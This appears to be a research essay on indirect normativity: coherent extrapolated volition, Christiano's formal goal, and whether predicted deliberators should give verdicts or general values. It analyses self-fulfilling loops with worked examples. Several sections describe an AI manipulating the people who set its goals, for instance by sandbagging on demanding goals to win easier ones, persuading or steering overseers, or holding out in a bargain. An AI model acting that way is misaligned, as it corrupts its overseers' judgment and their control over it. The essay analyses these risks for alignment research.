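# Asking a predicted deliberation for general principles instead of verdicts on an AI's choices

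## What is a predicted deliberation, and what can it be asked to produce?

In some proposals for aligning a very capable AI, the AI predicts what people would conclude after long and careful reflection, and acts on that conclusion instead of on goals its designers specify. The reflection need never happen, because the AI only has to predict its conclusion. The reflection it predicts is called a predicted deliberation, and the people in it, real or simulated, are the deliberators.

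A predicted deliberation is useful because goals are hard to state directly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes an AI trained to make humans smile, which may end up with a goal that can be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even a goal without that sort of loophole still carries the mistakes of whoever wrote it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, imagines the ancient Greeks giving a superintelligence the goal of glorious deaths in battle. The article argues that telling the machine to compute "what is right" would not have helped, because the phrase doesn't specify a computation, and that letting its goals drift would have changed them without ensuring improvement. Instead, the Greeks could have noticed that people revise their moral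 beliefs when they learn facts or hear new arguments, and had the machine work out where such revisions lead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. It specifies an AI's goal by describing a process that would find the goal, instead of stating it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that people may not know what they want or what is good for them, so they do better to hand part of the work of choosing values to a system that is better at cognitive work.

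The Arbital article gives a small example of the same thing. Someone asks a friend for orange juice, but the friend finds only lemonade and brings that instead, guessing that the other person would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. This correction is so slight that nobody thinks of it as imagining a different Fred. But suppose the question is how to write the code of a safe AI, and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would finish that education with different answers. An AI that acted on Fred's volition in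 this case would be acting on the views of someone today's Fred might not recognize.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone. The AI should do what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, *muddle* is self-contradiction, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. The AI should also need far more agreement to bring about a specific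 outcome than to prevent one. If spread and muddle grow too large, it should leave the matter pending, call a programmer, or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky leaves the form of the output open. The extrapolation may rewrite its own rules or replace itself with something else, so the output could be anything from advice on one decision to the design of a different AI. The Arbital article lists this among the reasons not to try CEV on a project's first advanced AI, calling CEV "a weird goal" that "involves recursion."

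### A simulated person with unlimited time

CEV is described in ordinary language. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal of this kind precisely enough that a computer could in principle evaluate it. His definition combines a mathematical model of a particular human brain with an idealized computer that has no limit on speed or memory. The brain model is the one that best explains a set of recordings of that brain. The simulated person sits at the computer's terminal and can work for as long as they like. They can make themselves a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, study ethics, and design and test other AI systems. At the end the process outputs a number, and the real AI's goal is to make that number high.

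The number can depend on what the AI does, because the people inside the simulation have enough computing power to work out what the AI and its surroundings are like. The AI never runs the simulation, which would be impossible. It reasons about how the simulation would probably end, just as someone can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. If the AI can follow ordinary human reasoning about people, it can tell that torture would score badly long before it has any idea what would score best.

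The AI may not be able to get even that far. An early critic suggested replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would then begin with an exhaustive search for the recordings that match. The goal would be mathematically unchanged. A person who knew where the hash came from could still say that torture would score badly, but an AI with only the formula could not. So a deliberation can have a definite outcome that the AI cannot predict. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's existing understanding of one another, by asking them or watching them. That reply seems good for an AI that already knows a lot about people, but weak for one that starts from brain recordings and a formula.

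Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal Christiano knew of that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. *Approval directed agents*, a later essay by Christiano, raises the worry that people in such an "outlandish" process, finding themselves inside a thought experiment, may stop caring much about the real world or decide that they live in a simulation. The essay instead proposes an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects an overseer to rate highest. With this agent, the imagined reflection can be as ordinary as a few hours at a desk.

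### What the deliberators can hand over

The deliberators might produce several kinds of output. The table lists them from most particular to most general, using the Arbital article's example of a household AI that goes to fetch orange juice and finds only lemonade. The ratings are invented.

| Output | Type | For the juice errand |
|---|---|---|
| Case verdict | one action → yes or no | "Bring the lemonade": yes |
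| Rating, V(a) | each available action → a number | Bring lemonade, 0.9; go back and ask, 0.7; drive to the shop, 0.3; take a neighbor's juice, 0 |
| Conditional policy | each possible series of observations → an action | If there is orange juice, bring it; if there is only lemonade, bring that; if the juice smells off, say so; and so on for everything the AI might see |
| Utility function, U(w) | each possible world → a number | One number for every complete course of events, including those in which the friend goes thirsty and those in which nobody ever asks for juice |
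| Principles in words | a text | "Bring what the person would choose if they could see the shelves. Never bring anything harmful." |

Verdicts and ratings concern the options in front of the AI at one moment, so the AI has to forecast the deliberators again for each new choice. The deliberators give a policy, a utility function or a set of principles once, and the AI applies it to many later choices. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* defines a rating, V(a), as how good the operator would consider action *a* upon reflection, and its agent estimates this value for the actions it is considering. Each rating is therefore a judgment of a particular case, even though V is a single function whose values someone could in theory write out in advance.

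The outputs also differ in how much they leave for the AI to do. Christiano compares two of them in another Arbital essay, *Indirect decision theory*. A utility function gives the worth of a whole world, as a person would judge it after idealized reflection. To choose an action with it, the AI has to calculate

E( U(w) | do(a) ),

the utility it should expect if it takes action *a*. That calculation needs two things which do not come with U. One is a set of probabilities for the possible worlds. The other is a reading of "do(a)", an account of what it means to suppose that the AI acts one way and not another, which is a disputed matter in decision theory. If the deliberators rate actions directly, they deal with both questions themselves in the course of rating, and the AI takes the action whose rating it expects to be highest. On the juice errand, U says how much worse a thirsty friend is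 than a contented one. It does not say how likely the shop is to be closed. The rating of 0.3 for driving there has already taken the shop's hours into account.

A more general output does not always leave the AI more to decide. A complete conditional policy covers far more situations than a verdict, but the AI only has to look up what it has observed and take the action the policy lists. With a utility function, it must predict the outcomes of its possible actions and choose one. With principles, it must also settle what the words mean, for instance whether very sugary lemonade counts as harmful.

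The form of an output can also mislead readers about how it was produced. Christiano's 2012 construction outputs a number that is formally a utility, but the simulated people may choose it however they like. They could simulate the AI, watch it reasoning about them, and set the number according to how well it behaved. They would then be judging the AI's conduct, as in a case verdict, even though the AI's designers asked for something more general.

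### The loop

That possibility makes the AI and the people whose reflection it predicts depend on each other. By design, the deliberators' conclusion determines what the AI does. If they also think about the AI, and their conclusion depends on what they expect it to do, then prediction and deliberation form a loop.

In symbols, let *d* be the deliberators' conclusion and *f*(*d*) the way the AI behaves if it predicts *d*. Let *g*(*b*) be the conclusion the deliberators reach if they expect behavior *b*. A conclusion is self-consistent when

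d = g( f(d) ),

which means that the deliberators would still give it if they knew that the AI had predicted it and acted on it.

Deliberators have ordinary reasons to think about the AI. To judge an action, they usually need to know its consequences, which include what the AI does next. For example, bringing lemonade is a better idea if the AI will also put orange juice on the shopping list.

Part of this dependence is causal. The Arbital article on CEV rejects simply having an AI predict what civilization will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would itself affect what civilization thinks. If the deliberation never takes place, no signal from the AI can reach the people in it, because they exist only in its forecast. But they can still work out what the AI would do and let that sway them. This is usually called acausal influence, where one reasoner's choice affects another's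 because the second works out what the first will do.

The loop could matter, first, because there may be several self-consistent answers. Suppose the friend who wants juice knows the AI's habits. If the AI usually brings substitutes, a friend who would accept only orange juice would have said so. This friend did not, so the deliberators conclude that lemonade is welcome and endorse substituting. If the AI usually comes back to ask, the friend had no need to spell anything out, so the deliberators learn nothing from the silence and endorse asking. Each answer holds up once the AI acts on it, but neither is necessarily the habit that serves the friend best. There may also be no steady answer. Yudkowsky illustrates muddle with a person who would not want a banana if given one, but would complain if not given one. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano uses a theorem of Brouwer's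 to show that some answer always survives further reflection if answers may be random, but that answer may not be the only one, or a good one.

A system can also drift into a self-consistent answer without anyone choosing it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes an imaginary prediction machine whose operators keep asking it the same question. Each forecast accounts for how people will react to the previous one, so the answers keep changing until one happens to reproduce itself. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) imagines a person answering questions with help from copies of the same arrangement. A commenter on it suggested a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again. These are thought experiments, and nobody has seen a predicted deliberation fail in this way. In both, an answer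 can pass the test just by reproducing itself. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes the same objection to moral reflection that stops once it would produce no further changes, since mistakes in the setup can make it stop in the wrong place.

The loop is also concerning because it may let the AI shape its own instructions. If the deliberators expect the AI to do excellent work toward an easy goal and poor work toward a demanding one, they have some reason to settle for the easy goal. An AI that understood this could have a motive to be the kind of AI they expect, so that it gets the easy goal. Readers of Christiano's 2012 proposal raised this danger almost at once, and disagreed about whether the simulated people could avoid it by refusing to take the AI into account.

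Deliberators who judge the lemonade have to picture the AI that will carry it. If they are instead asked what makes a future good, or how an assistant should treat a request it cannot meet as stated, they might answer without picturing that AI. Does asking for general values, a utility function or a conditional policy therefore weaken the loop? And what do people lose when they stop judging the AI's concrete choices?

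## Which parts of the loop does a general answer remove?

The loop is easiest to see when the deliberators give verdicts on individual cases. In the extreme version, a person answers each question with the help of a machine that predicts how they would answer other questions, so the machine's predictions have to match answers that depend on those predictions. Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* works out this version in detail.

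### Considered judgment

The person receives a question, Q, and has a few days to answer it. They can write programs, run experiments or consult a friend. They can also put any other question to a function J, which replies at once with a prediction of what they would say to it under the same conditions. Let R[Q, J] stand for the answer the person finally writes down. R depends on J, because better help leads to better answers, but J is supposed to match R. Christiano says that J reflects the person's considered judgment when

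J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q.

At that point, more reflection with J's help would change nothing. To build such a machine, he keeps a log of past questions and answers and trains an AI on it to predict the next answer. The person actually does the work about 1% of the time, and the AI's predictions are used the rest of the time.

This works well for questions that break down into simpler ones. To find out whether White can win from some chess position, the person asks J about every position White could move to. Each of those is a move closer to the end of the game, and the person can recognize checkmate without help. The answers for final positions determine the answers for earlier ones, so only the correct J satisfies the equation. But suppose the person forgets that a chess game can return to an earlier position. The answer about one position may then depend on the answer about another,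 which depends on the first. Answering "White wins" for both positions satisfies the equation, and so does answering "White loses" for both, even if the game is really a draw.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies the equation if J may answer at random. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument, which economists used in the 1950s to show that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. In a square with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome it causes running from 0 to 1 up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. If J can only answer yes or no, the line can jump across the diagonal without touching it, so J must be able to answer at random. For example, if a contrary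 person says no whenever J says yes, and yes whenever J says no, neither answer by J can match theirs, but if J tosses a fair coin, both say yes half the time.

The solution need not be unique or good. Christiano's example of a bad one is a "virus", V, which works like the brainwashing "universal answer" mentioned earlier. If J always returns V, the person always answers V, and the equation holds. He thinks this is unlikely, because people can answer some questions without J's help and it isn't clear that such a V exists. He is more worried that less extreme errors could spread between related questions, especially if the person uses J to search through an enormous number of possible answers.

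Christiano's main safeguard is to check everything, for instance by asking J beforehand whether looking at an answer would lead to a mistake. If enough checking were impossible, he would restrict the system to questions that, like the chess positions, always lead back to something the person can answer alone. In a later exchange about *Humans Consulting HCH*, he agreed that without this restriction there is a whole class of solutions, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

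### The medicine shipment

A loop can also have several solutions when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to divert a shipment of medicine to a town, and it will follow the deliberators' verdict. The town's clinics need a day to clear beds and set up cold storage, and they do this only if they predict that the verdict will be to divert.

| | Clinics have prepared | Clinics have not prepared |
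|---|---|---|
| Divert the medicine | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the deliberators expect the prediction to be "divert". Then the clinics will be ready, diverting is worth 10 and waiting 0, and the deliberators say "divert". If they expect the prediction to be "wait", the clinics will not be ready, waiting is worth 6 and diverting 2, and they say "wait". Both verdicts are self-consistent, but the town does better under "divert", which is worth 10 rather than 6.

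There is also a random solution. If the clinics prepare with probability *q*, diverting is worth 2 + 8*q* and waiting is worth 6 − 6*q*. These are equal when *q* is 2/7. If everyone predicts that the deliberators will say "divert" with probability 2/7, and the clinics prepare with that probability, the deliberators have no reason to say anything else. The expected value is about 4.3, which is worse than either steady verdict. Any of the three solutions would satisfy Brouwer's theorem.

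Now suppose the deliberators give no verdict and only output the four numbers in the table. These numbers are the same whatever anyone predicts, so the deliberators' answer no longer depends on the prediction. The AI has to choose for itself, and the clinics have to predict its choice. An AI that takes its own predictability into account will divert, because if it is the kind of AI that diverts, the clinics will be ready and the result will be 10. If it is the kind that waits, they won't be ready and the result will be 6.

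An AI that instead takes the clinics' preparation as given diverts if it believes they have prepared and waits if it believes they haven't. Either belief turns out to be true, so this AI faces the same two solutions that the deliberators faced. The problem has moved from the deliberation to the AI's decision procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is correct.

Deliberators who give verdicts could also take their own predictability into account. If they notice that the clinics will foresee whatever they conclude, they can conclude "divert" for that reason. So asking for values isn't the only way to get to 10. But it means that the AI, rather than the deliberators, has to reason well about being predicted, and designers can choose how the AI does this but not how the deliberators do.

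Economists have studied the same problem in governments. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. If houses are there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams. People know it will do this, so they build, and then the government builds the dams. Each of its decisions is the best one available at the time. The flood plain is worse than the medicine case in one way, because deciding case by case can only lead to the bad outcome there, while the AI with the medicine might reach the good one by luck.

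Kydland and Prescott assume throughout that everyone agrees on a fixed measure of how good each outcome is, and that the government takes the whole future into account. The bad result therefore comes from the government treating people's expectations as given, not from unclear values or short-sightedness. This is strong evidence that a utility function, however good, does not remove the problem by itself. The government can avoid the dams only if people can predict that it would refuse to build them even after the houses are standing.

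Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction for systems that learn to predict people. A prediction rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the data people produce while the first is in use. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would do better after people had reacted to that other rule. They measure success by accuracy, but the distinction also applies to the shipment, where diverting and waiting are both stable but only diverting is optimal.

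Stability is also much easier to check, because checking it requires only data from the rule already in use. An AI that has always waited has only seen clinics that were not ready. It can correctly conclude from its records that waiting does better in those conditions, but it can't learn from them what would happen if the town came to expect deliveries.

Learning systems therefore tend toward stable choices. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning algorithm with a common performance guarantee will end up at performative stability. The guarantee is that, in the long run, no single fixed choice would have done noticeably better on the data that arrived. It ignores how the data would have changed if the system had chosen differently. A survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), notes that the usual method of retraining on the latest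 data may never settle, or may settle on a stable point that is suboptimal and possibly unfair. So an AI that learns from experience could have perfect values for the medicine and still get 6.

An AI that counts its own effect has a reason to influence people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*: improving results by changing the people one is predicting instead of learning more about them. Steering the clinics is welcome in this example because the deliberators have already said what each result is worth. Steering the deliberators would be harmful, since the AI could improve its score by getting them to state different values. A safe design would need the AI to account for its effect on the clinics but be unable to improve its score by influencing the deliberators. This is easier to arrange if the deliberators' answer is fixed before the AI starts choosing.

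### How the AI reaches the deliberators

The medicine example leaves out most of the ways an AI's behavior can enter a deliberation. Asking for verdicts on individual cases lets it enter in at least four ways, and a standing answer affects each one differently.

Deliberators who judge a case need a case file, which will usually contain the AI's forecasts. For the medicine, the file has to include the chance that the clinics will be ready, but this depends on the verdict, so more than one forecast may be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the formula they choose for the readers' reactions, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct if the newspaper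 prints them. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the readers' last reaction, the forecast will approach 10% if it starts below 60% and 90% if it starts above. Deliberators asked whether to rescue the bank could therefore be given either 10% or 90% as an honest forecast, and might well reach opposite verdicts.

The forecasts might also be wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an AI rewarded for accuracy, and aware that its forecasts can influence the outcome, will often score higher by reporting a forecast that does not come true, even when exactly one forecast would have. A forecast that makes the outcome more certain can earn a higher score than an honest forecast of an uncertain outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

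A forecast can do harm even if it stays accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model has learned that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model becomes better at telling the two groups apart. The paper also proves that such models exist under fairly ordinary conditions, and finds them in simulations without assuming extreme treatment effects.

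A general answer keeps forecasts out of the deliberation. People can say how much an extra month of life matters compared with a month of side effects without seeing anyone's prognosis. The hospital still needs a forecast to apply their answer, and a bad forecast can still lead it to treat the wrong patients. But the forecast cannot change what the deliberators count as a good result, so someone can use their answer to discover that the hospital's policy is doing harm.

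An AI that asks for verdicts may also choose which cases to submit and how to word them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easier than medicine, so the child would score 10 with the goal of being a banker and only 1 with the goal of being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can pick its own goal by choosing whom to ask. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals what both think. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* when, as with the parents who agree, the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change.

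They also show that it is not enough to meet the weaker condition that the learner be unable to change the goal it should expect on average. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which color it plays, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that its goal is a win for White is one half either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal. An AI could do something similar to a deliberation by arranging which verdict goes with which situation, without making any particular verdict more likely overall.

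Christiano's design for considered judgment has a mild version of this channel. At first, he trains the predictor on random questions, but nearly all random questions are meaningless, so it could do well on them and still fail on every real one. His solution is to have the predictor generate training questions by predicting which ones are likely to come up. This makes the training more relevant, but the AI's predictions then help decide which questions the person actually answers.

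With a standing answer, people can write the question themselves before the AI does anything. However, every later choice then depends on that one question, so an AI that could choose the question's wording, or when people answer it, would influence all of those choices.

Persuasion is a further danger, because an approval-directed agent looks for whichever action will get the highest rating. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that when such an agent learns from a real overseer's ratings, its proposals will be optimized in such a way that merely viewing them distorts the overseer's judgment. Some safety researchers think this makes the approach unworkable. A predicted overseer would probably be vulnerable too. If the AI's model of the overseer is accurate, it includes the overseer's weaknesses, and a search through millions of proposals may find one that exploits them,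 even though nobody reads it.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that has to satisfy human preferences and can also change them. The AI might turn people into fanatics for some goal that is easy to achieve, or into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. The essay proposes testing for the first kind of manipulation by making a small change to the AI's own goal and seeing whether the people end up with different values. But the test fails for yes-men, because they would be useful to AIs with many different goals.

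Deliberators who state general values never see a proposal, so the AI has nothing to persuade them with. It will still search for outcomes that score highly under those values, and it may find some that score higher than they should. This could be as harmful as a persuasive proposal, but the error is in a fixed answer, which other people can examine before the AI uses it. When deliberators give verdicts instead, the AI can exploit them with a new persuasive proposal each time it asks.

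Finally, Christiano's predictor learns from a log of earlier answers, so one distorted verdict early on may affect many later ones. Kydland and Prescott studied a comparable process in which a government chooses a policy using a model of the economy, people adjust to the policy, and the government must update its model and choose again. In most of their examples the process settled on a policy worse than the best available one, and in some it never settled and made the economy less stable.

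If the deliberators answer only once, the AI has no later answers to influence, but they may want to revise their answer. People who review an AI's principles every ten years will have ten years of its behavior in mind, including whatever it did to make those principles look good. The loop remains, but the AI has far fewer chances to affect the outcome than it would with daily verdicts.

### When the deliberation is really independent

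The loop in the earlier equation for a self-consistent answer, d = g(f(d)), disappears if the deliberators reach the same conclusion, *g*, whatever behavior they expect from the AI. There is then exactly one self-consistent answer, and the AI can predict it without predicting itself. A standing answer achieves this only if the question contains no data about the case, the deliberators answer it only once, and the values they give do not depend on who will apply them.

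Deliberators can easily break the condition about case data by accident. In the medicine example, diverting to a town that isn't ready is worth 2 only if a certain amount of medicine spoils, so the four numbers are not the pure values they appear to be. The amount that spoils may depend on whether the AI later sends a refrigerated truck. To give the number, the deliberators would need to forecast the AI's behavior, which would put them back in the loop. A utility function over complete courses of events avoids this, because each course already includes everything the AI does. However, the deliberators then have to evaluate entire histories, which is much harder than rating a shipment.

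Whether the AI asks only once depends on how people run the process. If it can reject an answer as unclear and ask again, it can keep asking until it gets an answer it prefers.

The condition about who applies the values rules out some reasonable opinions. Deliberators might think it is worse for an AI to withhold medicine than for a nurse to, or want to give a trustworthy AI more freedom than an untrustworthy one. To give a single answer for all cases, they would have to describe the different kinds of AI and say what they want from each, without trying to guess which kind they are dealing with. Even if the question contains no case data and is asked only once, the deliberators may still work out what the AI is like and let that affect the values they state.

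A loop can be harmless even if it doesn't disappear. Suppose the deliberators' answer is a number, and changing the prediction by one unit changes their conclusion by at most half a unit. A theorem of Banach's, which both Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and Oesterheld and colleagues use, implies that there is only one self-consistent answer. We can get ever closer to it from any starting point by repeatedly predicting how the deliberators would react to the last prediction. The error at least halves each time, so after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of what it was. Any factor smaller than one also leads to a single answer, but slowly if the factor is close to one.

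This is a good reason to ask for values even when they won't be fully independent of the AI. Verdicts tend to magnify small changes in what people expect. In the medicine example, raising the chance that the clinics are ready from 28% to 29% changes the verdict from "wait" to "divert". Someone's view of how much a life matters is unlikely to change that abruptly when they learn something new about an AI. But no one seems to have measured how sensitive either kind of answer is. A single solution also need not be a good one. In the flood plain example, the government reaches only the wrong outcome when it decides case by case.

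### Shading the stated values

The deliberators may also bring the AI back into the loop on purpose. If they expect it to apply their values badly, they can state values different from their own to get better behavior. This is called shading here.

Suppose they expect an AI that takes the clinics' preparation as given and has settled into always waiting. If they reported their true values, the town would get 6. So they say that diverting to unready clinics is worth 7, although they believe it is worth 2. The AI then prefers to divert whether or not the clinics are ready. The clinics foresee this and prepare, and the town gets 10.

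The false number does harm when something unusual happens. Suppose that on one day in ten a power cut prevents the clinics from preparing, and the AI knows about it. An AI with the shaded values diverts anyway, for a true result of 2 on those days and an average of 9.2 overall. An AI that has the true values and accounts for its own predictability diverts on normal days and waits during power cuts, for an average of 9.6. So shading helps a lot if the AI would otherwise always wait, and does a little harm if it reasons well. The deliberators can't tell which values to state until they know which AI they are dealing with. Their seemingly general statement of values therefore depends on the behavior they expect, which brings back the loop.

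Central banking has a well-known parallel. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that society can benefit from appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. This lowers inflation, but the banker lets employment vary too much when there is a large supply shock. The ideal banker therefore gives inflation more weight than society does, but still a finite weight.

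Designers of AI systems also have reasons to give a system a goal that differs from their own. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird searching for worms in three dead-end corridors. In one experiment, the bird could only see a worm when it was at the same spot. They wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. When they gave it exactly this goal, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 it would have eaten by moving at random. Of the rewards they then tried, the one that led to the most worms gave a small weight to eating and a much larger weight to actions the bird hadn't tried recently in the same place. With it, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for a more capable bird that could keep track of where it had already looked.

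So the best reward depended on the bird's limitations. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. At eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no substitute did better than the designers' real goal. They conjecture that an agent without limitations never needs a different goal from its designer's.

If a learner changes over time, the best reward may keep changing with it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes a method for choosing rewards to suit the learner's current behavior. In an example from one proof, the designer starts by punishing only the worst action. Once the learner stops taking that action, the designer also punishes the second-worst, and so on. This is a sensible way to teach, but deliberators who did the same would have to keep watching the AI and changing their answer, so they would no longer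 be giving a standing answer.

Making the AI more capable wouldn't alone remove the need for shading. Sorg and colleagues found that greater capability did remove it for their bird, but nothing in the bird's world tries to predict the bird. The governments that Kydland and Prescott describe fully understand the consequences of their actions, and still do badly because other people anticipate them. Rogoff recommends a banker with different values for that situation, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't remove the need for one. The deliberators could safely state their true values only if they believed that the AI was both capable and good at reasoning about being predicted.

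An AI might also try to undo the shading. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an AI treats the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. It infers what true goal would have led the designer to choose this reward for the situations they had in mind, and it acts cautiously in new ones. In the paper's tests, this helped prevent harmful side effects when the designer had overlooked something. In the medicine example, such an AI might infer that the 7 was only meant to get the clinics to prepare, and that it should use the 2 during a power cut.

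But if the AI still takes the clinics' preparation as given and replaces the 7 with a 2 every day, it will go back to always waiting. Deliberators who foresee this may state an even higher number, and an AI that foresees that will subtract more. If it always subtracts exactly what they added, changing the number can't improve its behavior, and the only remedy is to change how the AI makes decisions.

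## Can the AI still influence a utility function that was settled without it?

Deliberators who shade the values they report have already predicted the AI. Suppose instead that they don't try to predict it, and write down a utility function once, as honestly as they can. Soon after Christiano published his formalization of indirect normativity on April 21, 2012, readers in a comment exchange under the post questioned the apparent conclusion that nothing the AI does could change what such deliberators write.

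### Dai's objection and Nesov's reply

Wei Dai had earlier proposed updateless decision theory, roughly the view that an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it observed anything. Dai pointed out that an AI trying to raise the simulated people's number might use acausal influence to make them return a definition that is easy to satisfy, and added that this seemed a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. If the AI's behavior can sway the people, it can sway their utility function as easily as their verdicts.

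Vladimir Nesov, who worked on the same family of decision theories, replied that the AI has no such control unless the people listen to it. He compared the situation to an AI box in reverse, because the people in the simulation have to keep the AI out rather than in. Their program should take no input and output its result blindly. They should also avoid running a copy of the AI inside the simulation, but Nesov did not count this as an extra problem because they should avoid running any dangerous AI there anyway, and Dai agreed.

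Christiano wanted the opposite. He wrote that once the simulated people were powerful enough, they would of course let the AI into their deliberation, because that is how they would control it. For example, they could use the number to reward the AI for replacing itself with a completely different sort of agent, which would require them to reason about the AI.

Nesov then distinguished two things that the AI might control. Let *D* be the deliberation, U_D the utility function it produces, and w(*a*) the world that results if the AI takes action *a*. The AI's score is

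score = U_D( w(a) ).

The AI is supposed to raise its score by changing the world, w, and not by changing *D*, the people who write the definition.

Dai doubted that the people would respect this separation. They would see it only as a safety rule, and might drop it once they knew enough theory to feel confident. They might simulate part of the AI, or work out what it would do under each candidate definition and choose between the definitions on that basis. Even if they did neither, a utility function that relies on a universal prior would already refer to the AI. Theorists often use such a prior to describe an ideal reasoner's beliefs. It gives some weight to every program that could be generating the world, and some of those programs contain the AI.

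Dai seems to be right about Christiano's construction. The simulated people have enough computing power to model the AI, so they will remain ignorant of it only if they choose to.

### How a program without inputs can be controlled

It may sound odd to talk about controlling a program that has no inputs. Its code fixes its output, just as arithmetic fixes the hundredth digit of pi. Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), explains what the phrase means using Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one box or two. The small box contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. The whole situation can be written as a program without inputs:

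world = (1,000,000 if predictor = "one", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if agent = "both", otherwise 0)

Here "predictor" and "agent" are also programs without inputs. Their code may look completely different, but they always give the same answer. Someone who looks for where the agent acts will find only the second bracket and conclude that taking both boxes adds $1,000. But the first bracket depends just as much on the agent's decision.

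The agent usually can't calculate the output of "world" directly, because it doesn't yet know what it will decide. But it can prove that the output is 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. It then takes one box. It never takes both, but it can't know which option it won't take until it has chosen. Nesov calls this way of influencing the output *ambient control*. The agent affects the result wherever the program depends on its decision, and part of its task is to find those places.

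This is the only sense in which an AI could control a deliberation that it merely predicts, since it doesn't interrupt the people or alter their thoughts. If the deliberation contains something that works like the predictor, the AI may be able to prove a statement such as "if I do poor work toward demanding goals, they will give me an easy one". Otherwise, the AI can only prove that the people return the same definition whatever it does. This argument applies to any kind of object they might return, so Dai was right that a utility function gives no protection by itself, and Nesov was right that ignoring the AI does.

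But to ignore the AI, the deliberators must do more than avoid simulating it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to resemble the agent. Deliberators who ask themselves how a clever machine would respond to a demanding goal are roughly predicting the AI's behavior. If their answer is right because it follows the reasoning this AI will use, the AI can influence them through that answer.

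### The proposal as a trade

Dai also suggested seeing Christiano's proposal as a trade. The AI has power in our world but cares only about a number that the deliberators decide in the simulated one. The deliberators care about our world but can't act in it, so the hope is that the AI will turn our world into a utopia in return for a high number. Dai called such an AI "instrumentally friendly". Earlier discussions of trade with unfriendly AIs across possible worlds had assumed that humane values would get only a small share of what such an AI controlled. Dai thought that its builders might get nearly all of it if they chose its goal and decision procedure carefully.

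But people who trade also bargain, and a bargainer does better when others expect them to be stubborn. The game below illustrates this with invented payoffs. The deliberators can give a strict definition, under which only a really good future scores well, or an easy one. The AI can comply by working for a really good future, or hold out by doing only work that would score well under an easy definition. The first number in each cell is how good the world turns out for the deliberators, and the second is the AI's score.

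| | AI complies | AI holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Easy definition | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |

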